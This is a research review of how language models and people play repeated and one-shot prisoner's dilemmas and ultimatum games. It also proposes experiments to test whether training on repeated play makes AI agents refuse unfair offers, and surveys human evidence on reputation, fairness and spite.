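The closest AI counterpart is an experiment by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025). They further trained (fine-tuned) Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model with about two billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each prompt, they showed the model the payoff table and both players' previous moves, and asked which action would achieve the highest possible score. They gave the actions neutral names so that the model could not simply recall what it had read about the prisoner's dilemma.

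Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards for training a model. In the main runs, the model played against either tit-for-tat or another model that was also learning. In the game, mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection earned each 1. If only one player defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0.

| Reward | What the model earned for a move |
|---|---|
| Game | Its own payoff |
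| Deontological | −3 for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both players' payoffs |
| Game and deontological | Its own payoff, minus 3 for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated |

With the game reward, the model learned to defect almost all the time, even against tit-for-tat. This is strange because over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns 30, while one who always defects earns 13 (4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine).

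The likely reason is that the reward for each move depended only on that round. Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating within any round, and the partner's retaliation affects only the reward for the next move. If so, the model played repeated games but learned from them as though each round were a separate game. An agent trained this way cannot discover that cooperating or retaliating increases its later rewards, so it cannot acquire the habit of doing either. Whether an agent's training counts as repeated play therefore depends on how its reward adds up over rounds as well as on how many rounds it plays.

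The moral rewards had the intended effects. The model with the deontological reward almost stopped defecting against cooperators. It also came to prefer cooperation in general, though its reward did not favour cooperating with a defector. The model with the utilitarian reward learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat, as expected, since cooperating raises the joint payoff by 2 points whatever the partner does.

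Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other two-by-two games with different payoffs, using new names for the actions and an opponent that moved at random. The deontological model kept to its rule of not defecting against a cooperator. The utilitarian model kept cooperating almost regardless of the payoffs, including in a game where this harms both players. In that game, each player earns 4 points if both choose the action that corresponds to defection, 1 if both choose the one that corresponds to cooperation, and nothing if they choose differently. Against a random opponent, defecting would have earned each player 2 points on average, while cooperating earned each of them 0.5.

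A model that had learned to value the joint payoff would have switched to the second action. This model seems to have learned the action that its reward favoured in training, and it gave up payoff by repeating that action in a game with different incentives. Tennant and colleagues suggest that training on a single game, in which cooperation was always the best choice, biased the model towards cooperation.

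Some of the transfer may come from models learning which position in the payoff table to choose, without learning anything about cooperation. When Tennant and colleagues reversed the order of both the rows and the columns in the table, the models trained on game payoffs looked more cooperative than those trained on moral rewards. The payoff-trained models chose cooperation about as often as they had chosen defection before, apparently because it was now in defection's old position. The prompts for the five games were also identical apart from the payoffs, so a model could do well by learning position alone.

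Tennant and colleagues also trained models on game payoffs for the first half of training and on a moral reward for the second half. The selfish strategy weakened but did not disappear, and these models cooperated less during training than models trained only on the moral reward. In later tests, however, the two groups played in much the same way. So further training with a different reward can remove most of a learned strategy, at least in a small model and over a few hundred updates.

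None of the tests was one-shot. Every prompt with a payoff table told the model that it had played this opponent before and what had happened last time. Replacing that sentence with one saying that the two would not meet again would have made these prompts one-shot tests. None of the games involved an offer that the model could refuse.

*Pedagogical Games* reports that a language model fine-tuned with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened after training on repeated public goods games but not on pairwise games of reciprocity, and only when the complexity of the games suited the model's ability. The result suggests that a model can learn very different things from two kinds of repeated game. But the rewards were explicitly moral, so the result does not show what an agent learns from repetition when rewarded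 only for its own payoff.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* is the most relevant to refusals, because its tests include the responder's decision in the ultimatum game. However, its training data consist of synthetic choices in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves after the other, and contain no long relationships from which agents could form a habit. In *Alignment Propagation*, Zheng, Hsing and colleagues train one agent to cooperate and study whether its behaviour spreads to untrained agents that interact with it in continuing groups. *MoralReason* (2025) trains language models to apply a chosen moral framework and tests them on unseen scenarios, but its training does not include repeated games.

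No published study appears to have rewarded AI agents for their total payoff in repeated games and then tested them in anonymous single games, so nobody has measured whether such training makes them refuse offers they should accept.

### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment would train identical copies of one model in repeated games that differ only in their continuation probability. Peysakhovich and Rand also changed the temptation to defect, which made the two environments more distinct but left it unclear which change mattered. Changing the temptation is unnecessary because, with their cooperative payoffs, continuation probabilities of 7/8 and 1/8 already fall on opposite sides of the 1/4 threshold for cooperation.

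Training would need a bargaining game as well as the prisoner's dilemma, so that some agents gain by refusing. Suppose a programmed proposer offers 2 units out of 10 until the responder refuses, and 5 in every round after that. The prisoner's dilemma partner plays tit-for-tat. The expected totals per game are:

| Policy | Continuation probability 7/8 | Continuation probability 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
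| Cooperate throughout | 32.0 | 4.6 |
| Defect throughout | 12.0 | 5.1 |
| Refuse the first offer, then accept | 35.0 | 0.7 |
| Accept every offer | 16.0 | 2.3 |

The partners follow the same programs in both groups, but cooperating and refusing offers raise an agent's total payoff only in the long games. If the partners learned too, they would adapt to the agents and soon behave differently in the two groups. Partners' behaviour can have its own effect on the agents, as the online experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand shows. The reward must be the total over all rounds of a game, so that a refusal gets credit for the better offers that follow it.

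An experiment that varies only the continuation probability also changes how many games fit into a given amount of training. In 8,000 rounds, an agent plays about 1,000 long games or 7,000 short ones, so the agent in short games sees seven times as many opening offers. Researchers could run one version of the experiment in which both groups play the same number of rounds, and another in which they play the same number of games. If both versions gave the same result, the number of opening offers probably wouldn't explain it.

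The experiment also needs agents with no training in games, to show whether training on long games raises refusals or training on short games lowers them. The untrained model in the study by Tennant and colleagues often failed to give a valid answer, so researchers could first reward every copy for answering in the right format, whichever action it chose, and then give some copies no further training.

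Another group of agents could train on a mixture of long and single games, each correctly labeled. These agents would have both the information and the incentive to learn a separate policy for each type. If they accept low offers in single games while agents trained only on long games refuse them, developers could prevent these refusals by changing the mixture of training games.

After training, every agent would play the same single games. As a dictator, it would decide how much to give. As a responder, it would face each possible offer, so researchers could find the lowest one it accepts. The instructions would state that there is only one round, that the partner is not a copy of the agent, and that nobody will learn what either player did. Researchers could then add back later rounds and onlookers separately. An agent that refuses offers equally often in every version is following a habit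 or a taste, while one that refuses only when somebody might respond is adapting to the game.

Some agents should train only on the prisoner's dilemma and others only on bargaining, and both groups should then be tested in single games on giving and on refusing low offers. In people, cooperative play affected giving but not refusals. If agents trained on bargaining refuse low offers but give nothing in the dictator game, they have carried over one specific behaviour, as Stagnaro and colleagues would predict. If training on one game changes both giving and refusing, the agents have learned something more general, such as a norm of fair division.

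Varying how the test game is presented would show how widely the behaviour generalises. The single game could appear in the same format as in training, then with the options in a different order, and then as the sale of a used bicycle to a buyer who is leaving the country. A habit that disappears when the options are reordered would matter little outside the laboratory. Researchers could also let the agent pay to reduce a greedy dictator's payoff, which it could not do in training. This would help distinguish a preference for punishing unfairness from a rule about refusing offers.

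Experiments should report lost payoff, because a refusal rate alone doesn't measure how much agents lose by refusing. In a hypothetical example, agents trained on long games refuse an offer of 2 units in 60% of single games, while agents trained on short games refuse it in 10%. The first group loses an average of 1.2 units per game and the second loses 0.2, so training on longer games increases the average loss by 1 unit. The same calculation applies to what agents give away as dictators.

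The unit of comparison should be the training run. A thousand answers from one trained model measure that model precisely but provide little evidence about whether another run would produce the same behaviour. Similarly, a large laboratory session counts as only one group. Tennant and colleagues repeated each training condition five times. Twenty runs per group would make the comparison much more reliable and should be feasible for small models, since each of their runs used a single graphics processor and, against tit-for-tat, about 5,000 moves.

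A model with two billion parameters might keep refusing because it doesn't understand the sentence saying there are no later rounds, and this would look the same as refusing out of habit. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask each model whether it will meet the partner again and what it would earn by refusing, then analyse separately the models that answer correctly. They would also have to repeat the experiment on larger models, which are more likely to understand the instructions and to negotiate on someone's behalf.

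## Whether language models treat a single encounter differently from a repeated one

Researchers have tested already trained language models in both one-shot and repeated games, but without controlling what the models were trained on. If habits from repeated play carry over, a model should play both kinds of game similarly, even when told plainly that there is only one round. If capable models instead adapt to the game, they should cooperate far less in the one-shot version.

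The results depend on the model and the prompt. When researchers instruct recent models to maximise their own points, the models defect in nearly all single games but often cooperate in repeated ones. Several small models behave much the same in both, and some large ones keep cooperating in a round they are told is the last. A weak reaction to the difference is consistent with the view that habits from training on repeated interactions carry over to one-shot games, but these studies cannot confirm it because they compare prompts rather than training histories.

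### What a fair test has to vary

A prompt can indicate in several ways how much longer a game is likely to last. A fair test changes one of these cues at a time and keeps the payoffs, the wording of the options and the record of past play the same.

The simplest cue to whether a game is repeated is the number of rounds, which the prompt has to state. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, but the prompt gave only the number of the current round, so the models could not know which round was the last. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% to the end, but this is not evidence that the models failed to exploit the last round.

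A test that varies the continuation probability instead should include values both above and below the threshold for cooperation, (T − R) / (T − P). A payoff-maximising player may have no reason to play differently at two values on the same side of the threshold.

Reshuffling partners after every round keeps the task long but prevents an ongoing relationship with any one partner. It creates a series of one-shot games only if the partners are also anonymous.

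An announced last round is useful because the partner and payoffs are the same as in the round before, and the only difference is that no more rounds follow. It still differs from a one-shot game, because a player may cooperate to repay a partner's earlier cooperation.

### Small models with reshuffled partners

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, had five small open models play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The models chose between "blue" (cooperate) and "yellow" (defect), with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In one condition the partner stayed the same, and in the other the prompt said that the opponent would change across rounds. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues. Cooperation rates were as follows:

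| Player | Same partner | Reshuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Falcon 7B | above 87% | above 87% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |

The fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, also cooperated more with reshuffled partners. Gemma's cooperation fell by 5 percentage points, the largest drop among the models, while people's fell by almost 28. Qwen earned 300 points from its 100 rounds with reshuffled partners because both sides always cooperated. It would have earned 400 by always defecting, since its partners had no memory and could not have retaliated.

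This is weaker support for the carry-over view than it appears, because the comparison changed more than the partner. In the reshuffled condition, Gao and Raffo also removed the record of play with the partner from the prompt and used an opponent without memory. Phi's rise from 28% to 50% may have happened simply because its prompt no longer showed past defections to react to. The prompt also told the models to act as human decision-makers with a limited ability to compute optimal strategies, which is an odd way to test whether they maximise payoff.

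Qwen's perfect record has another possible explanation. The prompt listed blue first, so a model that always picked the first option would appear to cooperate every time. Tennant and colleagues found that some of their models had similarly learned to pick a position in the payoff table. Gao and Raffo appear to have run each condition only once per model, and most of their models date from 2023 or 2024 and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the agents that companies deploy now.

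### Newer models in single and repeated games

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared single and repeated play directly, using mostly newer models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash at two settings and the older GPT-4o. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players name a price and each gains by naming slightly less than the other. They prompted every model to maximise its own total points.

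In single games, every model except GPT-4o defected consistently, in most cases 100% of the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though in the public goods game it contributed only about 20% of the time. When the same partners met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, the models' average payoff rose from 0.07 in single games to 0.59, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

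When partners changed every round, the average fell to 0.32 if each model could see its partner's recent moves, and to 0.23 if it could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. The models therefore responded to whether they would meet the same partner again. However, the visible records gave them a selfish reason to cooperate even with strangers, so these results don't isolate the effect of changing partners.

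CoopEval is the strongest evidence here for the adaptation view, because the models, payoffs and stated goal stayed the same while the prospect of future encounters changed. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models and games only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any single pairing.

GPT-5.2 also defected consistently in CoopEval's single games but usually began repeated games by cooperating in another study. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) paired it with people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, also with a continuation probability of 0.8, and it cooperated in the first round of at least nine out of ten games. The two studies used different prompts and partners, so this comparison is only supporting evidence for the difference CoopEval found within one experiment.

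### When another round becomes less likely

In early tests, language models responded little to the probability that a game would continue. Anwar and Georgalos describe an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 was unforgiving after a single defection and did not respond to changes in the probability of another round. They also cite an early version of a study by Kasberger and colleagues, in which pairs of GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates whatever the probability. In the later version of that study, Q-learning algorithms did respond to the probability.

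Later models differ in how they respond when a game is likely to end sooner. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) compared Gemini with OpenAI's models in games with a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. Gemini became less forgiving at 25% and defected unconditionally at 75%. OpenAI's models became more forgiving when the chance rose from 10% to 25%, the opposite of what a payoff-maximising player should do.

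Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model what it would do in the first round and after every possible outcome of a round. They repeated each question 50 times and varied the continuation probability from 0.99 to 0.5. At lower probabilities, Gemini 2.5 Pro was less likely to cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 was less likely to cooperate after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B did not change.

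Llama's flat response may not be a mistake. Pal and colleagues used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which gives a threshold of (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2. Llama's strategy was to retaliate permanently, so cooperating with a copy of itself was a best reply even at the lowest probability tested. Claude's strategy was more forgiving, and Pal and colleagues calculate that it was not an equilibrium at any of the probabilities tested.

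The same caution applies to CoopEval. Its models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in much the same way at continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, but all three are above the threshold for supporting cooperation, which is also 1/2 with CoopEval's payoffs. Similar play at these values therefore does not show that the models are insensitive to the continuation probability.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) included one-shot games, described in two ways. One prompt said that the game would last one round, and the other said that the chance of another round was zero. The two descriptions are equivalent, and people cooperated about equally often under both. The last column shows cooperation when the chance of another round was 0.75.

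| Player | One round | Zero chance of another | 0.75 chance of another |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3% | 9.2% | 37.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0% | 62.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 13.5% |
| o1 | 0% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

On average, the models cooperated in 16.2% of single games with the first description and 33.3% with the second. The two Claude models account for nearly all of that difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated just as much when the chance of another round was zero as when it was 75%, so merely mentioning further rounds may have been enough to make it cooperate. The percentages for single games are consistent with only 32 decisions per model and description. That would be enough to establish a gap as large as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but not the small ones.

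The OpenAI model o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were nearly as insensitive to the continuation probability, but they almost always defected. With these payoffs the threshold is about 0.54, so cooperating at 0.75 could have earned them more if their partners had reciprocated. These two models appear to treat every game as one-shot, the opposite of the error the carry-over view predicts. To distinguish the two errors, researchers need to report how often a model cooperates in one-shot games as well as how much its behaviour changes with the continuation probability.

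### When the last round is known

Pal and colleagues also had their models play one another for exactly ten rounds and told them so. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and in no earlier round. The other four models cooperated throughout, although defecting in the last round against a cooperating partner would have earned 5 points instead of 3.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found a similar split among newer models. He tested 25 models in games that included several prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, and the prompts stated the number of rounds. Cooperation in the ten-round games was as follows:

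| Model | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 99–100% | 56–57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 2.7% | below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than 54% of the time in the ninth round, so it did respond to the end of the game. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may simply not use backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

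The figure of 57% combines games against very different opponents, some of which always defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% after its opponent had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate 57% of the time in the last round if about 60% of its opponents had cooperated in the ninth. The decline in its cooperation from the first round could therefore be retaliation against defection rather than a response to the approaching end of the game. Affonso tested each of the largest models only once against each opponent in each game, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

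The Claude models in Affonso's experiment seem much less selfish than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in CoopEval. This may be partly because Affonso's models had a history with a partner, which gave them something to repay. The stated goal may also matter. Models in CoopEval were told to maximise their own points, whereas the sample prompt that Affonso shows gives the rules and the history and then just asks for a choice.

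Researchers already knew that such instructions affect play. Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 cooperative, competitive, altruistic or selfish personas, and found that its behaviour matched them to some extent. Pal and colleagues found that a single sentence could have a large effect on newer models. When they added "Maximize your own number of points" to a prompt about a repeated game, Claude Sonnet 4 switched from a forgiving strategy to almost always defecting.

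That switch would lose points in a long game against tit-for-tat. A model that defects in a single game after such an instruction might therefore be reacting to the selfish wording rather than to the lack of future rounds. Researchers should run single and repeated games both with and without the instruction to separate these explanations. CoopEval's repeated games partly address this concern, because the models cooperated in many of them under the same selfish goal.

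### When nobody will find out

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on one-round prisoner's dilemmas. In some prompts they told the model that future opponents would see its choice, and in others that the choice was anonymous and would leave no record.

Jung and colleagues found that making the choice public raised cooperation by an average of 11.6 percentage points in three reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering, but by only 3.9 points in two models trained mainly to follow instructions. When given no information about the opponent's reputation, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the other two 20%.

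If these models cooperated mainly to protect their reputation, anonymity should have reduced cooperation much more. The carry-over view predicts this small effect, which also counts against the idea that these models adapt well to secrecy. But all five models are small, and the test did not measure whether they understood that an anonymous choice could have no later consequences.

### Why a model might not react

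If a model plays a single game the same way it plays a repeated one, the simplest explanation is that it didn't notice the game would be played only once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reacted differently to two descriptions of the same single game, which fits this explanation well. One control is to describe the single game in several equivalent ways, then ask the model how many rounds remain and whether anyone will learn what it did.

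A correct answer would not prove that the information affected the choice. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studies how a reasoning model processes evidence such as payoffs and past moves during a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Researchers could use similar methods to check whether a model represents single and repeated games differently when it chooses.

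In repeated games, Jung and colleagues reminded models that maximising the immediate payoff might not give the highest total over the whole game. Qwen3-8B then distinguished generous partners from exploitative ones much better, and the gap between its cooperation rates with the two rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B did not improve. Qwen could evidently take later rounds into account but did not do so fully without the reminder. A matching control for single games would tell the model that its choice cannot affect later payoffs.

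A model's play can also change with prompt details unrelated to whether the players will meet again. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) keeps a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed and varies the persona, the wording of the instructions and the format of the history, with 30 simulations per condition. The same design would show whether a model's play differs more between single and repeated games than it does across these prompt changes.

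Points in a prompt may not affect a model's choices, since it does not spend them and has no particular reason to seek more unless the prompt gives it a goal. The control is to vary how many points a player gives up by cooperating. Pal and colleagues did this in repeated games where each player got 10 points for mutual cooperation and x for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 + x and a lone cooperator got 0. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's score for that round by x, whatever the partner does.

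As x rose, most models cooperated less, and GPT-5 came close to always defecting. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same strategy for every x below 10. Payoffs therefore affect how most of these models play, but may have very little effect on Claude when the prompt does not tell it to maximise them. The same test in anonymous one-shot games would be more informative, because there a model that gives up payoff gets nothing back later. A second version could tell the model that the points are a client's money and that its task is to earn as much as possible for the client.

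A model may also repeat what it has read about famous games. Its training text probably includes both praise for tit-for-tat in repeated play and the standard advice to defect in a single prisoner's dilemma. Recall could therefore make a model look cooperative in one test and perfectly adaptive in another. Neutral labels for the options don't disguise the game enough if the payoffs are still the textbook 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the main experiments by Pal and colleagues.

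A better control would keep the familiar story and labels but change the payoffs so that cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. A model that still defects is probably repeating the standard answer. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models may have done best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it appears often in training text. But the newer models also defected consistently in the less familiar traveller's dilemma, so recalling the answer to one famous game does not fully explain their behaviour.

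Training a model to be agreeable could make it cooperate in single games even if it has no habit from repeated play. If people rate helpful and considerate answers highly, a model trained on those ratings may choose whichever option looks kinder. Jung and colleagues describe their instruction-tuned models as showing "passive compliance". Llama 3.1 8B was more likely to cooperate after its partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated, which is hard to explain as a habit of reciprocity.

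Affonso's results also suggest that training affects cooperation. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer explained more of the variation than a model's size or generation did. But developers' methods differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of training for approval.

The most direct control is to test the same model before and after the training that may have made it agreeable. If it cooperates in anonymous single games only after that training, agreeableness is the likelier explanation. If it already cooperated before, it may have learned to do so from human text. The ultimatum game offers another test, since an agreeable model should accept a low offer, while one with a habit of holding out for better terms should refuse it.

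## Whether refusals of unfair offers come from reputation, fairness or spite

A responder who turns down 2 units out of 10 may want a reputation that brings her better offers later. She may also want to punish the proposer for an insulting offer, dislike having less than someone else, or enjoy the proposer's loss for its own sake. The refusal looks the same in all four cases. In an anonymous one-shot game, where refusing can't improve later offers, concern for reputation should not lead her to give up money, but the other three motives still could.

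Experiments on people can separate reputation, fairness and spite as motives for refusing unfair offers, and no single motive explains what people do. Studies of language models have mostly measured how readily models refuse, without varying the conditions that would show why. Some recent models accept almost any offer, but others refuse offers below a minimum that can be as high as half the sum.

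### Four motives and five tests

Suppose a responder cares about her own payoff and has exactly one other motive, which is strong enough to make her refuse an offer of 2 units out of 10 when future partners are watching. The table shows what she would choose in five anonymous situations. In the first three, the offer is still 2.

| Test | Reputation | Negative reciprocity | Dislike of inequality | General spite |
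|---|---|---|---|---|
| No later partner learns of her choice | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The proposer keeps 8 either way and never learns of her choice | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| A random device sets the offer | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| She divides 10 units as a dictator | Gives nothing | Gives nothing | Gives up to half | Gives nothing |
| She can pay 1 unit to destroy 3 of a partner who offered her half | Does not pay | Does not pay | Does not pay | Pays |

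General spite is a wish to lower other people's payoffs whether or not they have done anything wrong. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, a research plan from the Center on Long-Term Risk, distinguishes it from vengefulness, which is spite towards those who have wronged the agent. A vengeful responder makes the same choices in all five tests as one who acts from negative reciprocity.

The other entries follow from the earlier models of spite and envy. If the proposer keeps 8 whatever the responder does, a responder with spite weight s values accepting at 2 − 8s and refusing at −8s, so she accepts however spiteful she is. A responder with envy weight α values accepting at 2 − 6α and refusing at −8α. She also accepts, because refusing would lose her 2 and widen the gap from 6 to 8.

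In the dictator game, giving away 1 unit narrows the gap between the players by 2. A dictator who dislikes being ahead therefore gives if closing the gap by one unit is worth more than half a unit of money to her. Someone who dislikes only being behind gives nothing, so this test can miss a dislike of inequality. In the last test, paying turns an equal split of 5 each into 4 for the responder and 2 for her partner. A spiteful responder prefers this if 4 − 2s exceeds 5 − 5s, so s must be above 1/3. Researchers could detect milder spite by making it cheaper to destroy the partner's money.

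An agent that habitually refuses any offer below 3, without considering the consequences, will refuse even when the proposer keeps 8 and never finds out. None of the four motives would lead to that refusal, so the second test is the most useful one for detecting habits that carry over from repeated play.

### When refusing hurts only the responder

Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, had people play an impunity game, in which a responder who refuses gets nothing but the proposer still keeps his proposed share. Between 30 and 40% of responders refused unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. The refusal rate was similar in a private version of the impunity game, in which the proposer never learned what the responder had done.

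Responders in the private version could not hurt the proposer, reduce inequality, build a reputation or show the proposer that they were angry by refusing. Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that emotions commit people to refusing unfair treatment, much as feelings of insult do in Aumann's account of rules. On these figures, roughly half of ordinary refusals might persist even when refusing achieves none of these aims.

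Other experiments have found less of this behaviour. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, participants refused unfair offers 33.3% of the time in the ultimatum game but only 6.5% of the time in the impunity game. Proposers did not know which game they were playing, so more generous offers in one game cannot explain the gap. The experimenters conclude that people refuse mainly to affect the proposer's payoff, but accept that emotions may still drive refusals in the ultimatum game.

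In *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions*, people refused significantly more than 0% of unfair offers in private, and significantly more in public than in private. Reputation could also have affected their public choices. In *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes*, responders refused offers of 15, 10 or 5 yuan out of 50 more often when refusing also cost the proposer money.

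People refuse unfair offers more often when refusing has some effect, but estimates of how many refuse even when it has no effect range from about 6% to 40%. An AI agent that learned from records of human behavior could have picked up some of these futile refusals, but the human evidence is too inconsistent to predict how many.

### When later partners can see a refusal

*The nature of human altruism* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) tested the effect of reputation by changing what proposers knew. Subjects played ten ultimatum games, each with a new partner and 10 units to divide. Responders set a minimum acceptable offer in every game. In one condition, proposers saw how the responder had treated earlier offers, so a responder could gain by appearing tough. In the other, proposers did not see this history.

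Responders who began without visible records demanded about 3 units on average, then raised their minimum to more than 4 as soon as proposers could see their records. Those who began with visible records lowered their minimum immediately when the records were hidden. Of 94 responders, 82% demanded more when their record was visible, and the rest demanded about the same in both conditions.

Responders demanded about 3 units when no later partner would know and more than 4 when later partners would, so they clearly understood when a reputation could help them. This counts against the idea that people refuse offers in anonymous games because they don't notice that nobody will find out. Reputation explains the increase, but not why responders demanded 3 units when no later partner would know. They might have disliked the unfairness, acted partly out of habit, or had some doubt that their choices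 were really secret.

A refusal can also help later responders without giving the refuser a reputation. In another experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, proposers met a different responder in each of ten rounds. After a refusal, they raised their next offer by 7% of the sum, or 0.7 units out of 10. Among people, the higher offer benefits a stranger. If the later responders are copies of the same AI model as the refuser, and the higher offers last for three deals, the copies gain 2.1 units from a refusal that cost one of them 2 units. Fehr and Fischbacher report the increase only for the next round, so it may not last for three deals.

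### When nobody chose the offer

In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, Blount (1995) found that responders accepted unequal offers more readily when a random device made them than when a person did. The payoffs were the same either way, so neither a dislike of inequality nor general spite can explain the difference. People seem to refuse partly because someone has chosen to treat them badly.

The proposer's alternatives also affect how people respond. *Fairness overrides reputation* describes experiments in which the proposer chose between two splits. Responders refused a split of 8 and 2 much more often when the proposer could have chosen 5 and 5 than when the only alternative was 10 and 0. In the experiment by Falk and colleagues, 44.4% refused in the first case and 8.9% in the second. When the proposer had no choice but to offer 8 and 2, 18% of responders still refused. They cannot have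 been punishing the proposer's decision, so they probably disliked the inequality, wanted the proposer to lose, or refused out of habit.

A computer opponent is a less informative control than a random device. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* reports that people refuse significantly less when they believe the proposer is a computer. But if no person receives the computer's share, responders have nobody to envy or harm, as well as nobody to blame, so the drop in refusals doesn't show which of these matters. A test for AI agents should therefore draw the offer at random and give the remaining 8 units to a real person who had no say in the split.

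### What refusers give away

Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, had the same people play the ultimatum game and the dictator game with €20. One study used a representative sample of 754 adults from a city, and the other 623 university students. Responders stated in advance which offers they would accept. In the city sample, 45.5% would accept nothing less than an equal split, compared with 18.8% of the students.

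As dictators, most of these strict responders gave away half the money (70% in the city and 72% at the university), but 17% in the city and 15% at the university gave nothing. People who gave half or nothing were more likely to insist on an equal split than people who gave something in between. Brañas-Garza and colleagues conclude that some people refuse out of fairness and others out of spite. They regard refusing unequal offers while giving nothing as an unmistakable sign of competitive spite.

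This interpretation is too strong. A person would also refuse low offers and give nothing as a dictator if she resented being treated badly but felt no duty to share, or if she disliked inequality only when she was behind. The figures imply that about 58 people in the city sample and 18 students behaved this way. To find out how many of them were spiteful in general, researchers would need to test how many would pay to harm a partner who had treated them fairly.

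*Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* separates people who refuse unfair offers by whether they also pay to punish unfairness towards someone else. Of 453 participants, 263 refused at least one unfair offer. On average, they were no more or less prosocial than those who refused none. But the 144 refusers who also punished on behalf of others averaged 0.35 on a measure of prosocial behaviour with a mean of zero, which implies that the other 119 averaged about −0.33. The paper calls these 119 spiteful punishers, but some of them may have cared about insults to themselves but not to strangers.

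### How often language models refuse

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a University of Chicago working paper, asked six models for the smallest share they would accept of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. They varied whether the proposer was a person or another AI, and whether the model was playing for itself or advising a person. They put each version of the question to each model at least 50 times, and also asked the models what they would offer as proposers. The averages were as follows:

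| Model | Smallest share accepted | Share offered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 (a 32B distilled version) | 16.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | 67.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 62.3% |

These minimums indicate how the models would respond to offers if they acted on their answers, though Araujo and Uhlig did not measure acceptance offer by offer. GPT-5 mini would accept almost anything. An offer of 20% exceeds the average minimum of four of the six models, and an offer of 40% is still below Mistral's.

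Responses varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.2's minimum was at least half the sum except when it was playing for itself against another AI, when it was much lower. According to the regressions, Gemma and DeepSeek, like people, accepted smaller shares of larger sums, with their minimums falling from more than 20% of $10 to between 3 and 4% of $10,000.

Llama 3.3 did the opposite when it played for itself against another AI. Its estimated minimum acceptable offer rose from about 2% of $10 to about 53% of $10,000. It would therefore accept $1 out of $10 but reject $4,000 out of $10,000, and none of the four motives obviously explains this.

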